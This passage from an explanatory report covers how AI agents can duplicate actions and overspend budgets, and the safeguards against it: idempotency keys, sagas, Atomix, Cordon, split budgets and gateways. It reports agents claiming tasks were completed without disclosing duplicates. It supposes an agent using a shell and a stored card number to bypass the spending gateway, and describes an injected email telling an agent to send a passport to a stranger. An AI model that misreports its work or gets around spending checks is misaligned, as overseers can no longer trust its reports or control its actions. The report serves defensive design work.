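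The model doesn't need to handle these retries. Adyen's *API idempotency* says developers can safely resend a payment with the same key after a timeout, and Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* says the company's Ruby library does this automatically.

### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a benchmark that tests what agents do after a failure. It simulates six services, including billing, email and social media, and gives agents tasks such as charging three customers or announcing a software release. It causes one of twelve kinds of fault at a chosen step, then grades the agent against a ledger of everything that actually happened. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models and three production harnesses.

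Six of the models count as frontier models. They duplicated actions at very different rates depending on the fault:

| What went wrong | What the agent received | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded but the server reported a failure | Server error | 8% |
| The request was still in flight and took effect later | Timeout | 56% |
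| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. This works when only the reply is missing, but it fails for a late commit, where the action takes effect after the caller has timed out, because there is nothing to find yet. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout when posting to LinkedIn, didn't find its post in the list of posts, and posted again. The original appeared 90 seconds after the agent first sent it. GPT-6 Astra, facing the same fault, asked the human operator to check and made only one post.

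When a request is delivered twice, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key on the first request can prevent the duplicate, so eight of the nine models had rates of 74% or 75%.

These percentages apply to episodes in which Li caused that fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. They also depend on how many of the simulated tools accept keys. Every task told the agent to do each action exactly once, which may make the percentages lower than they would be in ordinary use. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates after late commits rose from 58% to 71%.

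Giving models a way to check whether an action had gone through could increase duplicates. Frontier models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent actions when a lookup showed the action immediately and 31% when it showed the action after a delay, but only 13% when they had no lookup tool. Without the tool, they asked the operator in 87% of cases.

Agents rarely reported duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A lead agent that relies on its subagents' reports would therefore miss most of these duplicates, so the budget software needs to compare its records with the seller's.

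The choice of harness made little difference to the duplicate rate. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI had rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal loop running the same models. But many client libraries retry automatically below the model, repeating the request before the model can check anything. Adding such retries cut the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

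### Why checking first is not enough

Late commits are difficult even for a perfectly careful agent. Suppose A orders the font license without a key:

| Time | If the first order got lost | If the first order was slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A sends the order | A sends the order |
| 30 s | The request times out | The request times out |
| 35 s | A looks up its orders and finds none | A looks up its orders and finds none |
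| 40 s | A orders again and pays $20 | A orders again and pays $20 |
| 90 s | Nothing more happens | The first order arrives, and the company charges another $20 |
| Total charged | $20 | $40 |

Until A orders again, it has the same information in both columns, so it cannot work out by reasoning which one it is in.

Li proves that this problem affects every method that relies on checking alone, if the action has no key. Suppose a method always finishes the task within time T of the timeout when the first request got lost. It can only do so by sending a second request, so it must send one by time T. Now suppose the first request is merely slow and takes effect at time δ after the timeout, and that new effects take a further time λ to show up in a lookup. Until δ + λ, the agent gets the same answers as if the request had been lost. So if

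δ + λ > T,

the agent sends its second request as before, and both take effect. Li states the result for longer delays, δ > T + λ, but the argument works under this weaker condition too.

An agent can avoid the duplicate by never retrying, but then it fails whenever the first request was lost. If a request can stay in flight for at most a known time Δ, the agent can instead wait Δ + λ after the timeout before checking. An empty result then means the request was lost.

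In LIMBO, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request made a duplicate, almost always because they allowed for λ but not for the time in flight. For example, if an email leaves 90 seconds after the request and takes another two minutes (λ) to appear in the Sent folder, it becomes visible at 210 seconds. An agent whose request timed out at 30 seconds and that then waited two minutes would check at 150 seconds and find nothing.

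Li also had the software enforce a wait before any retry, and compared this with offering keys on every action that needed one:

| Method | Success with a fixed 90-second delay | Success with delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Mean time per episode with varying delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
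| Keys, which the software adds automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Success here means every action happened exactly once. Waiting works very well if the delay has a short, known limit, but few services publish that limit.

### Why keys work, and when they don't

Li's second result is that keys are enough to make a request take effect exactly once, provided the service executes each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. The agent resends the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation, which ensures that at least one copy takes effect. At most one does, because every copy has the same key, including any that arrive late or that the network delivers twice.

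The proof assumes that keys never expire. With a 30-minute window, A's retry could pay for the font at one minute, and the key would expire at 31 minutes. If the slow first order arrived at 45 minutes, the service would treat it as a new order and charge again. Keys therefore prevent duplicate charges only if the delay is limited, though a 24-hour window usually makes that limit easy to meet.

In LIMBO's normal setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. When Li made all eleven accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. Li added this test after writing the original plan, so it is exploratory, but the effect is large and agrees with the proof.

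The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key or changed it on the retry. After late commits, none of the 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries did. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and the action happened twice in both cases. A harness can prevent this by setting the key and ignoring any key from the model.

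Without a key, an agent can look for more evidence, wait, undo something or ask a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, tested software that lists every situation consistent with what the agent has seen. It blocks any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any of those situations, however unlikely. With this protection in place, two small models completed 30 of 58 tasks when a planner suggested each next step, and 9 of 58 when they only received the evidence. When no language model was involved, the planner and three simpler programs each completed 28 of 37 tasks. The software needs a list of possible outcomes and delays in advance, which few real services would supply.

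### A wrapper that checks before retrying

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts the check in a wrapper around each tool. After an unclear failure, the wrapper looks up whether the action succeeded and allows one retry if it did not. In 300 runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, covering two simulated tasks and three fault levels, the wrapper reduced duplicate actions. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

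These results look much better than Li's because Mansoor and colleagues used an easier comparison, an unprotected agent told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li tried the same kind of wrapper on models that could decide for themselves, and it made almost no difference to the strong ones, which were already checking. For Claude Opus 5.5, every action happened exactly once in 77% of episodes, with or without the wrapper.

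In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the unprotected agent. The difference between the two wrapper versions is too small to show which is better, but it is consistent with Li's result that a retry after a failed lookup can still create a duplicate.

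The wrapper also sends a key, calculated partly from the contents of the request and the current block of time. The key stays the same throughout one wrapped call. But if the agent calls the tool again in a later block, or words its request differently, the wrapper sends a new key for the same purchase.

A wrapper can also make a model less careful. Li tested a more elaborate wrapper that told the model it would check before any identical retry. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol's requests for operator help fell from 12% to 3% of late-commit episodes, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

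### Sagas

A program that can't prevent an unwanted effect may be able to undo it. Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for long database jobs. A saga is a series of separate transactions, each with a compensating action that reverses it as far as possible. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds no rental car, the saga cancels the hotel and then the flight:

book flight → book hotel → car fails → cancel hotel → cancel flight.

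Each booking takes effect immediately, so the saga doesn't hold locks while the agent works. But other people and programs can see a booking, and may act on it, before the saga cancels it.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a compensating action is a new action with its own permissions and its own ways of failing. For example, if an agent's request for a $5 partial refund times out and the agent sends it again without an idempotency key, the customer may receive $10.

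Actions are harder to undo when several agents are involved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with others that have acted since. If agent C registers a domain name and agent B orders business cards printed with it, cancelling the domain makes the cards useless.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for recovery features in 50 systems, including 38 agent products. None of the agent products offered saga-style compensation for outside effects, though two cleaned up some of their own failed writes. Of 128 public reports of people using recovery features of any kind, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. Most reports came from GitHub issues, which people usually write when something goes wrong, so these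 counts don't measure how often recovery fails. In one case especially relevant to parallel agents, a user of the coding tool Kilo Code found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

### Why a refund does not restore the rule

Suppose the font company charges A twice and later refunds the second $20. A has now paid the right amount overall, but the refund hasn't restored the rule "never charge the customer twice". Let N be the number of charges made so far. The rule is

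N ≤ 1 at every moment,

and N can only go up. Once it reaches 2, no later action can make the rule true again. Li's grading follows the same logic and counts a refunded duplicate as a duplicate.

A refund can at least bring the total back under a spending cap, though the cap has still been broken. Before the refund arrives, the bank might charge an overdraft fee, or the budget software might refuse B's photographs because it has counted a charge that the company will later reverse.

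A company could reasonably choose a weaker rule that refunds can satisfy, such as "by the end of the month, nobody has paid more than they owe". For many small purchases, refunding the occasional duplicate may be cheaper than preventing every one. But this works only for actions that can be reversed well enough. Sending an apology, for example, doesn't undo an email the recipient has already received.

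### Holding effects back with Atomix

The alternative is to delay an effect until the software knows that it should happen. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that groups an agent's related actions into a transaction and treats each action according to its type:

| Type of action | Example | When it runs | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable booking | Immediately | Atomix runs the compensating action |
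| Bufferable | A change to a local file | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email or a bank transfer | When the transaction commits | Atomix never sends it |

When an agent books a holiday, Atomix makes the reservations immediately because the agent needs real confirmations. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. Once all the calls have returned, Atomix closes the transaction to further actions, waits for any earlier work on the same bookings to finish, and checks that nothing the agent read has changed. Then it commits and sends the email, or drops the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

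Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 workflows that should have ended without an email, with 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, such as a broken tool or outdated data.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore an earlier state and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

The saga sent the email under four of the five causes, so its total of 400 mostly reflects which causes the researchers chose. It doesn't mean that sagas fail 80% of the time in practice. Two older methods also sent no emails by mistake, but they needed code written specially for the email tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out.

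For ordinary recovery, Atomix had no clear advantage over restoring an earlier state. When 30% of tool calls failed in a set of customer-service tasks, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, restoring an earlier state finished 16, and sagas finished about two. Atomix's main benefit is therefore holding back actions that nobody can undo. That depends on developers labelling each tool correctly, as the 300 misclassified emails show. The prototype also runs in a single process, so it doesn't yet cover agents spread over several machines.

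### Checking a whole task with Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds effects back, but because a series of actions can break a rule even if each one looks harmless. In their example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, writes a summary, and prepares a Slack message from that summary. Cordon makes file changes in a private copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. It records which results led to which actions, then checks the whole task before it saves the files or sends anything.

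Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each broke a rule. Without protection, all 45 violations went through. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar risks. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

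Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, because Cordon only had to discard the private copy. Approvals added more time, raising the average task from 25.6 seconds to 31.4 when a reviewer approved every risky task.

An outbox doesn't remove the problem of timeouts, since the final send can also time out. If Cordon crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if its records for the idempotency key show that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person to review. The outbox should therefore store a payment's idempotency key with the payment order, so that every attempt to send the order uses the same key.

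### Which effects can wait

Software can hold an effect back if the agent can carry on without its result and the delay does no harm. The website project has examples of both kinds:

| Effect | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email announcing the finished site | Yes | No later step needs a reply |
| Set of photographs | Usually | The agent can arrange the page with free previews |
| Domain name | At some risk | Somebody else may register it first |
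| Rented server | No | The agent needs the server to install the site |

A held purchase still needs a reservation, or the orders waiting in the outbox could together exceed the cap when the software releases them.

Atomix also can't make two irreversible effects atomic by holding them, because it has to release them one after the other. If the first payment succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only stop and record what happened. Avoiding this requires help from the sellers, such as card pre-authorization. If only one effect is irreversible, the agent can leave it until everything else has succeeded.

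When an irreversible step can't wait, someone has to decide in advance whether it is worth the risk. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* requires explicit permission for actions that have no compensating action to reverse their effects. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* likewise argues that the user should decide at that point, and that making other steps very easy to undo changes how people and agents treat irreversible ones. Li found no sign that models take extra care with irreversible actions on their own. After an unclear failure, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The software that runs the tools therefore needs its own list of irreversible actions.

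## Dividing a budget among subagents on different machines

The reservations described earlier all go through one shared database. If subagents run on different machines, they can't buy anything when their connection to that database breaks. The lead agent can avoid this by giving each subagent a share of the budget to spend without asking. Khan's split budget worked this way, but inside a single program, where parent and children can't lose contact. Between machines, messages can get lost and a subagent can crash halfway through a payment, so it is harder to tell which money is unspent.

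### The allocation rule

The obvious rule is that the children's budgets must add up to no more than the parent's. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write it as

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

where bᵢ is the budget of child i and B is the parent's. The parent can divide the money equally, in proportion to how hard each task looks, or by request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs. When a child finishes, its unspent budget goes into a pool for the others.

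They tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing up to 100,000 tokens. The allocations never exceeded the total, but this is a weak result because the software checked the sum when it handed out the budgets. Agents could still overspend their budgets because the software checked usage only after each call. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. A 15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000 tokens. Reserving the most tokens a call could use before making it would have prevented this overrun, but reservations can also fail if they are released too early.

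### A refund that comes too early

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example of a budget for two payments. A controller, the software that manages the workers, lets workers A and B make one payment each.

| Event | Budget records | Payments actually made |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A has 1, B has 1 | 0 |
| B pays | A has 1, B has 0 | 1 |
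| A reserves its unit and sends a payment, but gets no reply | A has 1 reserved | 1 |
| The controller times out, declares A dead and refunds its unit | The parent has 1 | 1 |
| B receives the refunded unit and pays again | Nothing left | 2 |
| A's original payment completes | Nothing left | 3 |

The allocations never added up to more than two, yet the workers made three payments. The cause is a late commit, as in the last section. Idempotency keys don't help here because B's second payment is a different purchase with its own key, so no service would treat it as a repeat.

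A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem either, because the controller still can't tell a lost payment from a slow one.

### How the money stays accounted for

Zhu and Wang's protocol treats the budget as a set of units, each of which has exactly one owner or status at any time. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The controller gives a worker a credit, a block of units that only this worker can spend. The same transaction removes those units from the parent.
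2. Before paying, the worker's software reserves enough units for the highest possible charge. It saves the reservation to disk with the receiver, the exact payment and an idempotency key.
3. Just before sending the payment, the software moves the units into quarantine and signs a permit for that one payment.
4. A gateway checks the permit and carries out the payment.
5. The software releases the units from quarantine when it receives signed evidence. A receipt settles the actual charge and frees the rest. A certificate that the payment did not happen, and no longer can, frees everything.
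6. If no evidence arrives, the units stay in quarantine unless an administrator writes them off for good.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate so that the software can determine which units are safe to release after a crash. If it crashes after reserving units but before quarantining them, its records prove that no payment went out, so it can release the units when it restarts. Once the units are quarantined, the records can no longer rule out a payment. A cleanup program that released every pending reservation could therefore cause overspending by releasing quarantined units.

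To transfer units to another machine, the sending machine first removes them from its balance, so neither machine can spend them while the transfer is pending. A single record of the transfer then changes once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". If the sender misses the reply and tries again, the receiving machine repeats its earlier answer and doesn't add the units twice.

After every step, including a crash, the ledger must satisfy

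available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | Its owner can spend it now |
| In transit | It has left one machine, and the other hasn't accepted it |
| Reserved | The software has set it aside for a payment it hasn't released for sending |
| Quarantined | The payment may have gone out, and its outcome is unknown |
| Committed | A receipt shows that the worker spent it |
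| Forfeited | An administrator has written it off |
| Issued | The original budget |

If a budget covers both dollars and API calls, the equation applies to each separately, so an agent can't turn unused calls into extra dollars.

With this protocol, the example with two workers goes differently:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
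| B pays and gets a receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A sends its payment and gets no reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The controller times out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B asks for another payment, and the software refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A's payment completes, and its receipt arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Leases and fencing

The controller still needs a way to replace a worker that has stopped responding. One common tool is a lease, which gives a worker control for a limited time. Khan sketches a central service that would lease budget to programs on other machines, but didn't build it.

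A lease alone is unsafe because, if a program pauses or the network delays its request, the request can arrive after the lease has expired (Kleppmann, 2016). In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

The usual remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up with each new owner. In an example from the documentation of Hazelcast, a distributed data platform, client 1 takes a lock with token 1 and then pauses so long that it loses the lock. Client 2 takes over and presents its higher token to the shared service. When client 1 resumes and tries to write, the service rejects the write. The coordination system etcd comes with two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease problem and this solution.

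The service rejected client 1's write only because client 2 had already presented its token. Zhu and Wang therefore have the controller send the new number, which they call an epoch, to every gateway before a replacement worker can use any of the old worker's money. From then on, the gateways accept no new payments from the old epoch.

Raising the epoch doesn't free any money by itself, because it can't reverse a payment from the old worker that may already have been accepted. The replacement can get the old worker's remaining credit only after every payment under that credit has ended in a receipt, a certificate that the payment didn't happen, or a write-off.

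### Subagents with two parents

A subagent may also receive work from two others. Suppose one subagent chooses fonts, another chooses photographs, and a third combines their results. The first two each pass the third a reference to a $20 credit. If both references point to the same credit, adding them would give the third subagent a budget of $40 when only $20 exists.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by comparing the units themselves. Imagine that every dollar in the budget has a number. If X₁ and X₂ are the sets of dollars behind the two references, the software may combine them only if

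X₁ ∩ X₂ = ∅,

meaning that they have no dollar in common. Two references to dollars 1 to 20 fail the test, while dollars 1 to 20 and dollars 21 to 40 pass and make $40. The software must also use up both old credits in the transaction that creates the new one, or somebody could still spend them separately. A real system would store ranges of numbers, not a record for every dollar.

The subagent can also keep the two credits separate and choose which one to use for each purchase. In any case, using another agent's results doesn't give the subagent a right to that agent's money.

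### Four conditions

Zhu and Wang show that the protocol needs four conditions at once. With a budget of a single unit, dropping any one of them is enough to break the limit even if the other three hold:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each unit has only one owner | Two workers reserve the same unit for different payments, and both payments succeed |
| Each reservation leads to at most one payment | The receiver pays twice for one reservation, and the ledger shows one payment |
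| The receipt reports the full charge | A payment costs one unit but its receipt shows zero, so the software frees a unit that is already spent |
| The fence is in place before anyone reuses the money | A new worker spends the unit, and the gateway then accepts the old worker's payment too |

Most existing tools provide only one or two of these. An idempotency key can ensure the second, for example, but it doesn't stop two workers from spending the same dollar on different things. The third failed in Khan's simulation of providers that under-reported usage, even though the budget code was correct.

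The guarantee also depends on the receiver, and Zhu and Wang distinguish three kinds. The best can reject requests from old epochs and report later what happened to any payment. The second only issues receipts, so the money for a payment with an uncertain outcome may stay locked forever. The third provides no evidence beyond the agent's own report, so the ledger can balance even when real spending exceeds the limit.

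A ledger can balance even if somebody issues too many budgets. If two managers each issue a $100 budget against a card that should be charged at most $100, agents can spend $200 while both managers' ledgers still balance.

### Models, crashes and untested parts

The proofs are written by hand and cover an abstract version of the protocol. Zhu and Wang also ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. Their model of payments, with two units and two actors, had 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. A model of splitting and combining credits, with four units, had only 21 states.

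They then deliberately added faults to both models. When the first model refunded money after a timeout, the checker found an unsafe refund at a depth of four. In the second model, a join that accepted old, overlapping certificates turned four units into eight.

The payment model stores one location for each unit, so it can't represent a unit with two owners, which is one of the main failures the protocol is meant to prevent. This makes the model's clean result less informative, though the smaller model does cover this failure.

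A more realistic test kept the budget and the gateway's records in separate SQLite databases and killed the processes at chosen moments. A separate checker program examined the records of ten runs, including nine forced crashes, and found no violations. The checker did catch a version that refunded money after a timeout.

This prototype didn't move credits between machines or combine credits from two parents, which are the operations that matter most for distributed subagents. Only the small models and the proofs cover them. Everything ran on one computer, without language models or a real payment provider. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, which develops agent-governance technology, and they haven't released the code. A reader can check the early-refund example by hand, so it doesn't depend on any of this.

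### When the network splits

Suppose the connection between two offices fails when the budget has money for one more payment, and neither office owns that money. Zhu and Wang prove that the system can't let both offices keep spending it. Consider three cases:

1. Only the first office gets a request. If it has to keep working without contacting the second, it approves.
2. Only the second office gets a request, and it approves for the same reason.
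3. Both offices get a request. Each has the same information as when it was the only one, so both approve, and the budget pays for two purchases instead of one.

Random choices don't help, because if each office sometimes approves when it is alone, both will sometimes approve together. The system has to either let at least one office refuse or accept that it may overspend.

Dividing the money before the connection fails lets each office spend its own share without the two together exceeding the budget. An office that runs out has to stop, even if the other has plenty left.

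### Bounded counters

Database researchers had already developed this kind of advance division. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) adapts O'Neil's escrow method to databases with copies in several data centers. Its bounded counter gives each copy a share of what is left to spend. If a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, three copies might each get 10 of the 30 available units.

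A slightly later state of the same example looks like this:

| Copy | Created | Received | Gave away | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The copies have 20 units left, so the counter stands at 30. No copy needs up-to-date information about the others. Only the first copy can spend or give away its units, so it always has a complete record of what has left its share. A copy may learn late about units coming in, so it can underestimate what it has but never overestimate it.

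Copies also rebalance in the background. When one runs low, it requests half the difference between its remaining budget and that of a copy with more. No copy transfers more than half of its remaining budget per request.

Balegas and colleagues tested the design in three Amazon data centers in the United States and Europe. An ordinary counter that checked the balance and then subtracted exceeded its limit, and the excess grew as they added clients. The bounded counter never exceeded its limit, but it took about 2 milliseconds longer than the ordinary one under light load, with occasional longer waits when a copy had to fetch units from elsewhere.

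A single counter in one data center was also safe, but simultaneous updates kept colliding. Half the operations failed with 100 clients, and 90% failed with 200.

Later work applied the idea to money. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) uses a bounded counter for a health system's budget, and *Stingray* (2025) uses one for cryptocurrency balances.

Payments by agents differ from database updates when a machine is lost for good. Balegas and colleagues say that the other copies can recover a failed data center's share from their record of it, though that record may lack the center's last few updates. If the number exists only in the database, losing those updates doesn't break its limit. But a card charge still stands after the machine that made it is lost, so recovering an agent's share this way could repeat the early refund by making spent money available again.

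### The price of splitting in advance

Splitting a budget leaves some money with subagents that don't need it. If 50 subagents get $20 each from a $1,000 budget and only ten have anything to buy, $800 goes unspent, yet a subagent that needs to make a second $20 purchase is refused.

A static split can also leave money unused in remainders too small for another purchase. If a thousand subagents get $39 each and each makes one $20 purchase, $19,000 of the $39,000 budget is left over. In general, n agents making purchases of c dollars can leave almost nc dollars unused this way. A race on an unprotected shared counter can cause overspending of (n − 1)c dollars, which is about the same amount.

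Model calls make this worse because, as in Khan's split budget, each share has to cover a whole reservation. In the earlier example, 100 subagents have $100 between them, and each makes one call to GPT-6 Astra that turns out to cost $0.40. An equal split gives each subagent $1.

| Output limit (tokens) | Reservation per call | Calls allowed, $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | $6.60 | 0 |
| 25,000 | $1.45 | 0 |
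| 8,000 | $0.60 | 100 |

If the budget is split into fixed shares, no call ever runs at either of the higher limits, even though all 100 calls together would have cost only $40. All 100 could run at any of these limits with a shared budget if some of them waited.

The third drawback is that money can stay locked. Suppose a worker with $1,000 left sends a $20 payment and disappears, and the seller can't say what happened. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, the controller can't pass on the other $980 until it resolves the payment or writes off the $20. Writing it off is usually the better choice. But if a manager then adds another $20 to make up the loss, spending could end up $20 over the original limit.

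Giving workers smaller shares and topping them up more often leaves less money idle. If the controller hands out $40 at a time, a lost worker can lock up at most $40, but workers must contact the controller more often and will run out of money sooner when the network fails. Zhu and Wang also suggest keeping small emergency reserves in several places and moving money before a planned disconnection.

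Most teams of agents don't need to split their budget. In Balegas and colleagues' tests, a message's round trip between the western United States and Europe took about 160 milliseconds, a small delay for an agent that spends several seconds choosing its next step. Splitting makes sense if agents must keep buying while the network is down, or if so many share one budget that a single record can't be updated fast enough.

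## Where the check is made

A shared budget record can't stop a purchase that bypasses it. Suppose the website's gateway has reserved $20 for agent A and refused agent B's order. B also has a shell, which lets it run any command on its machine, and a settings file there contains the company's card number. B can order directly from the photo library and bring total spending to $110. The gateway's arithmetic would still be correct, but its total would omit B's order.

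### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that every protected action must go through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder named it as a principle of computer security in 1975. To test for it, a developer can list everything an agent has access to and see whether any of it allows a payment that bypasses the gateway.

| What the agent has | Can it pay without the gateway? |
|---|---|
| Only a tool that sends orders to the gateway | No |
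| A shell, but no payment credential and no other network connection | No |
| A shell, a card number and an open network connection | Yes |
| A browser signed in to a shop that has saved the card | Yes |
| A card number but no network connection | Not by itself, but it could pass the number to an agent that has one |

Blocking suspicious commands in the harness is a weak remedy, because an agent with a shell can make the same request in many ways, including with a script it writes itself. Keeping the card number in the gateway and closing every other route to the outside is safer. If the other routes stay open, the agent can still order without the card number from sellers that deliver first and invoice later.

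### Six places for a limit

| Place | Spending it can count | How spending gets past it | Can it check and act in one step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the model has read about | The model makes a mistake, or a web page misleads it | No |
| Harness | Calls by the agents it runs | Another harness, or a shell with its own credential | It can check and reserve in one step, but the payment comes later |
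| Gateway | Every call that goes through it | Any credential that works without it | The same as the harness |
| Model provider's cap | Model usage on one account | Other accounts, and purchases from anyone else | Possible in principle, but current caps count late |
| Tool's own database | Every change to its own records | An administrator's script, or a purchase recorded elsewhere | Yes |
| Payment network or ledger | Payments from one card or wallet | Another card or wallet | Yes, if it keeps the running total |

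The harness is the easiest place to add a check. According to Peng and Wu, for example, Omnigent's budget rules check a session's spending or a user's spending that day, then deny a call or ask the user about it. But if two colleagues run separate harnesses on their own laptops, neither harness counts the other's purchases unless both use the same record.

A gateway can cover both laptops, but even with an atomic counter it has to reserve enough money for each call. Hadrian, a gateway for model calls, reserves an estimated cost, $0.10 by default, before it forwards a request. Under a $10 limit, 100 simultaneous calls would all fit, since 100 × $0.10 = $10. If each call then cost $0.40, the total would be $40. This is the earlier bound for reservations that are too small, B + nd, with d = $0.30.

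The tool's own database provides the strongest check on stock, quotas or credits that the company itself holds, but for a card payment it can only record the reservation and the result.

### Keeping credentials inside the gate

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gateway, the Airlock, designed for complete mediation, meaning that every tool call is checked. The agent runs in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. With each call, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the call can't break the agreed rules. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is correct.

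Let C be the rules. The agent must prove that

C(s′) holds for every state s′ that the call could lead to from any state s consistent with what the agent can see.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent and limits its commitments to €2,000, including fees. The agent books a hotel for at most €900. The proof is easy because the total stays under €2,000 even if the hotel charges the full €900. A second booking at that price would bring the total to €1,800, and no valid proof could exist for a third.

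The agent also reads an email with instructions to send the family's passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks the transfer without having to recognize the email as an attack, because the contract allows only the consulate to receive the passport.

For a simple spending cap, the proof is just one comparison, and a conditional update does that with much less machinery. Proofs are more useful for rules that a program can't easily decide by itself. The part of the design that matters most for a budget is how the Airlock handles payments:

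1. The Airlock keeps the payment credentials, so only its own payment code can send an instruction.
2. Before sending an instruction, that code records it in a protected register with the recipient, a spending limit and an identifier.
3. The entry stays in the register even if the request times out.

For instruction j, let aⱼ be the actual charge, uⱼ the limit in the instruction and rⱼ the amount reserved in the register. With a budget of B, the argument is

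Σaⱼ ≤ Σuⱼ ≤ Σrⱼ ≤ B.

The Airlock ensures the second and third inequalities. The first depends on the provider, which must honour the limit in each instruction. If it charges $22 on an instruction for at most $20, spending can exceed the budget even though every proof was correct. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized their framework in the proof language Lean, but no proof about the Airlock can establish how a payment company behaves. If the provider does honour its limits, the bound still holds after the Airlock shuts down, as long as nobody can issue new instructions.

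The paper covers one agent under one contract, but it counts every process that runs for the agent as part of that agent, so three subagents could share an Airlock. The Airlock runs one call at a time, and each proof must use information published after the last agent call. In the website example, B and C couldn't use proofs based on the old $70 total once A had paid. Sharing slows the subagents down because a slow payment delays every other call. A new request also replaces one whose proof the Airlock is still checking, so busy subagents could keep displacing each other's requests.

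Two Airlocks that share a card could overspend it together, like the two managers who each issued a $100 budget. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend leaving a margin for whatever the account's other holders are allowed to withdraw.

They also permit direct access if no possible use of it could break the rules. For example, a company could give B a prepaid card holding $20 and lower the gateway's cap from $100 to $80. Their design can also leave a network route open from the sandbox to the model provider, and that route needs its own check if the budget also covers model calls.

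### What model providers' caps do

A provider's cap has a big advantage over a gateway because it covers calls made with a stolen or forgotten key on the same account. In OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a hard limit makes requests fail with error 429, but an administrator who enters a monthly limit must also turn on a separate setting to enforce it. The cap's weakness is that it can take effect late, and OpenAI warns that some extra usage can go through while the limit propagates through its systems.

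| Control | What happens at the limit | How quickly it acts | Requests already running |
|---|---|---|---|
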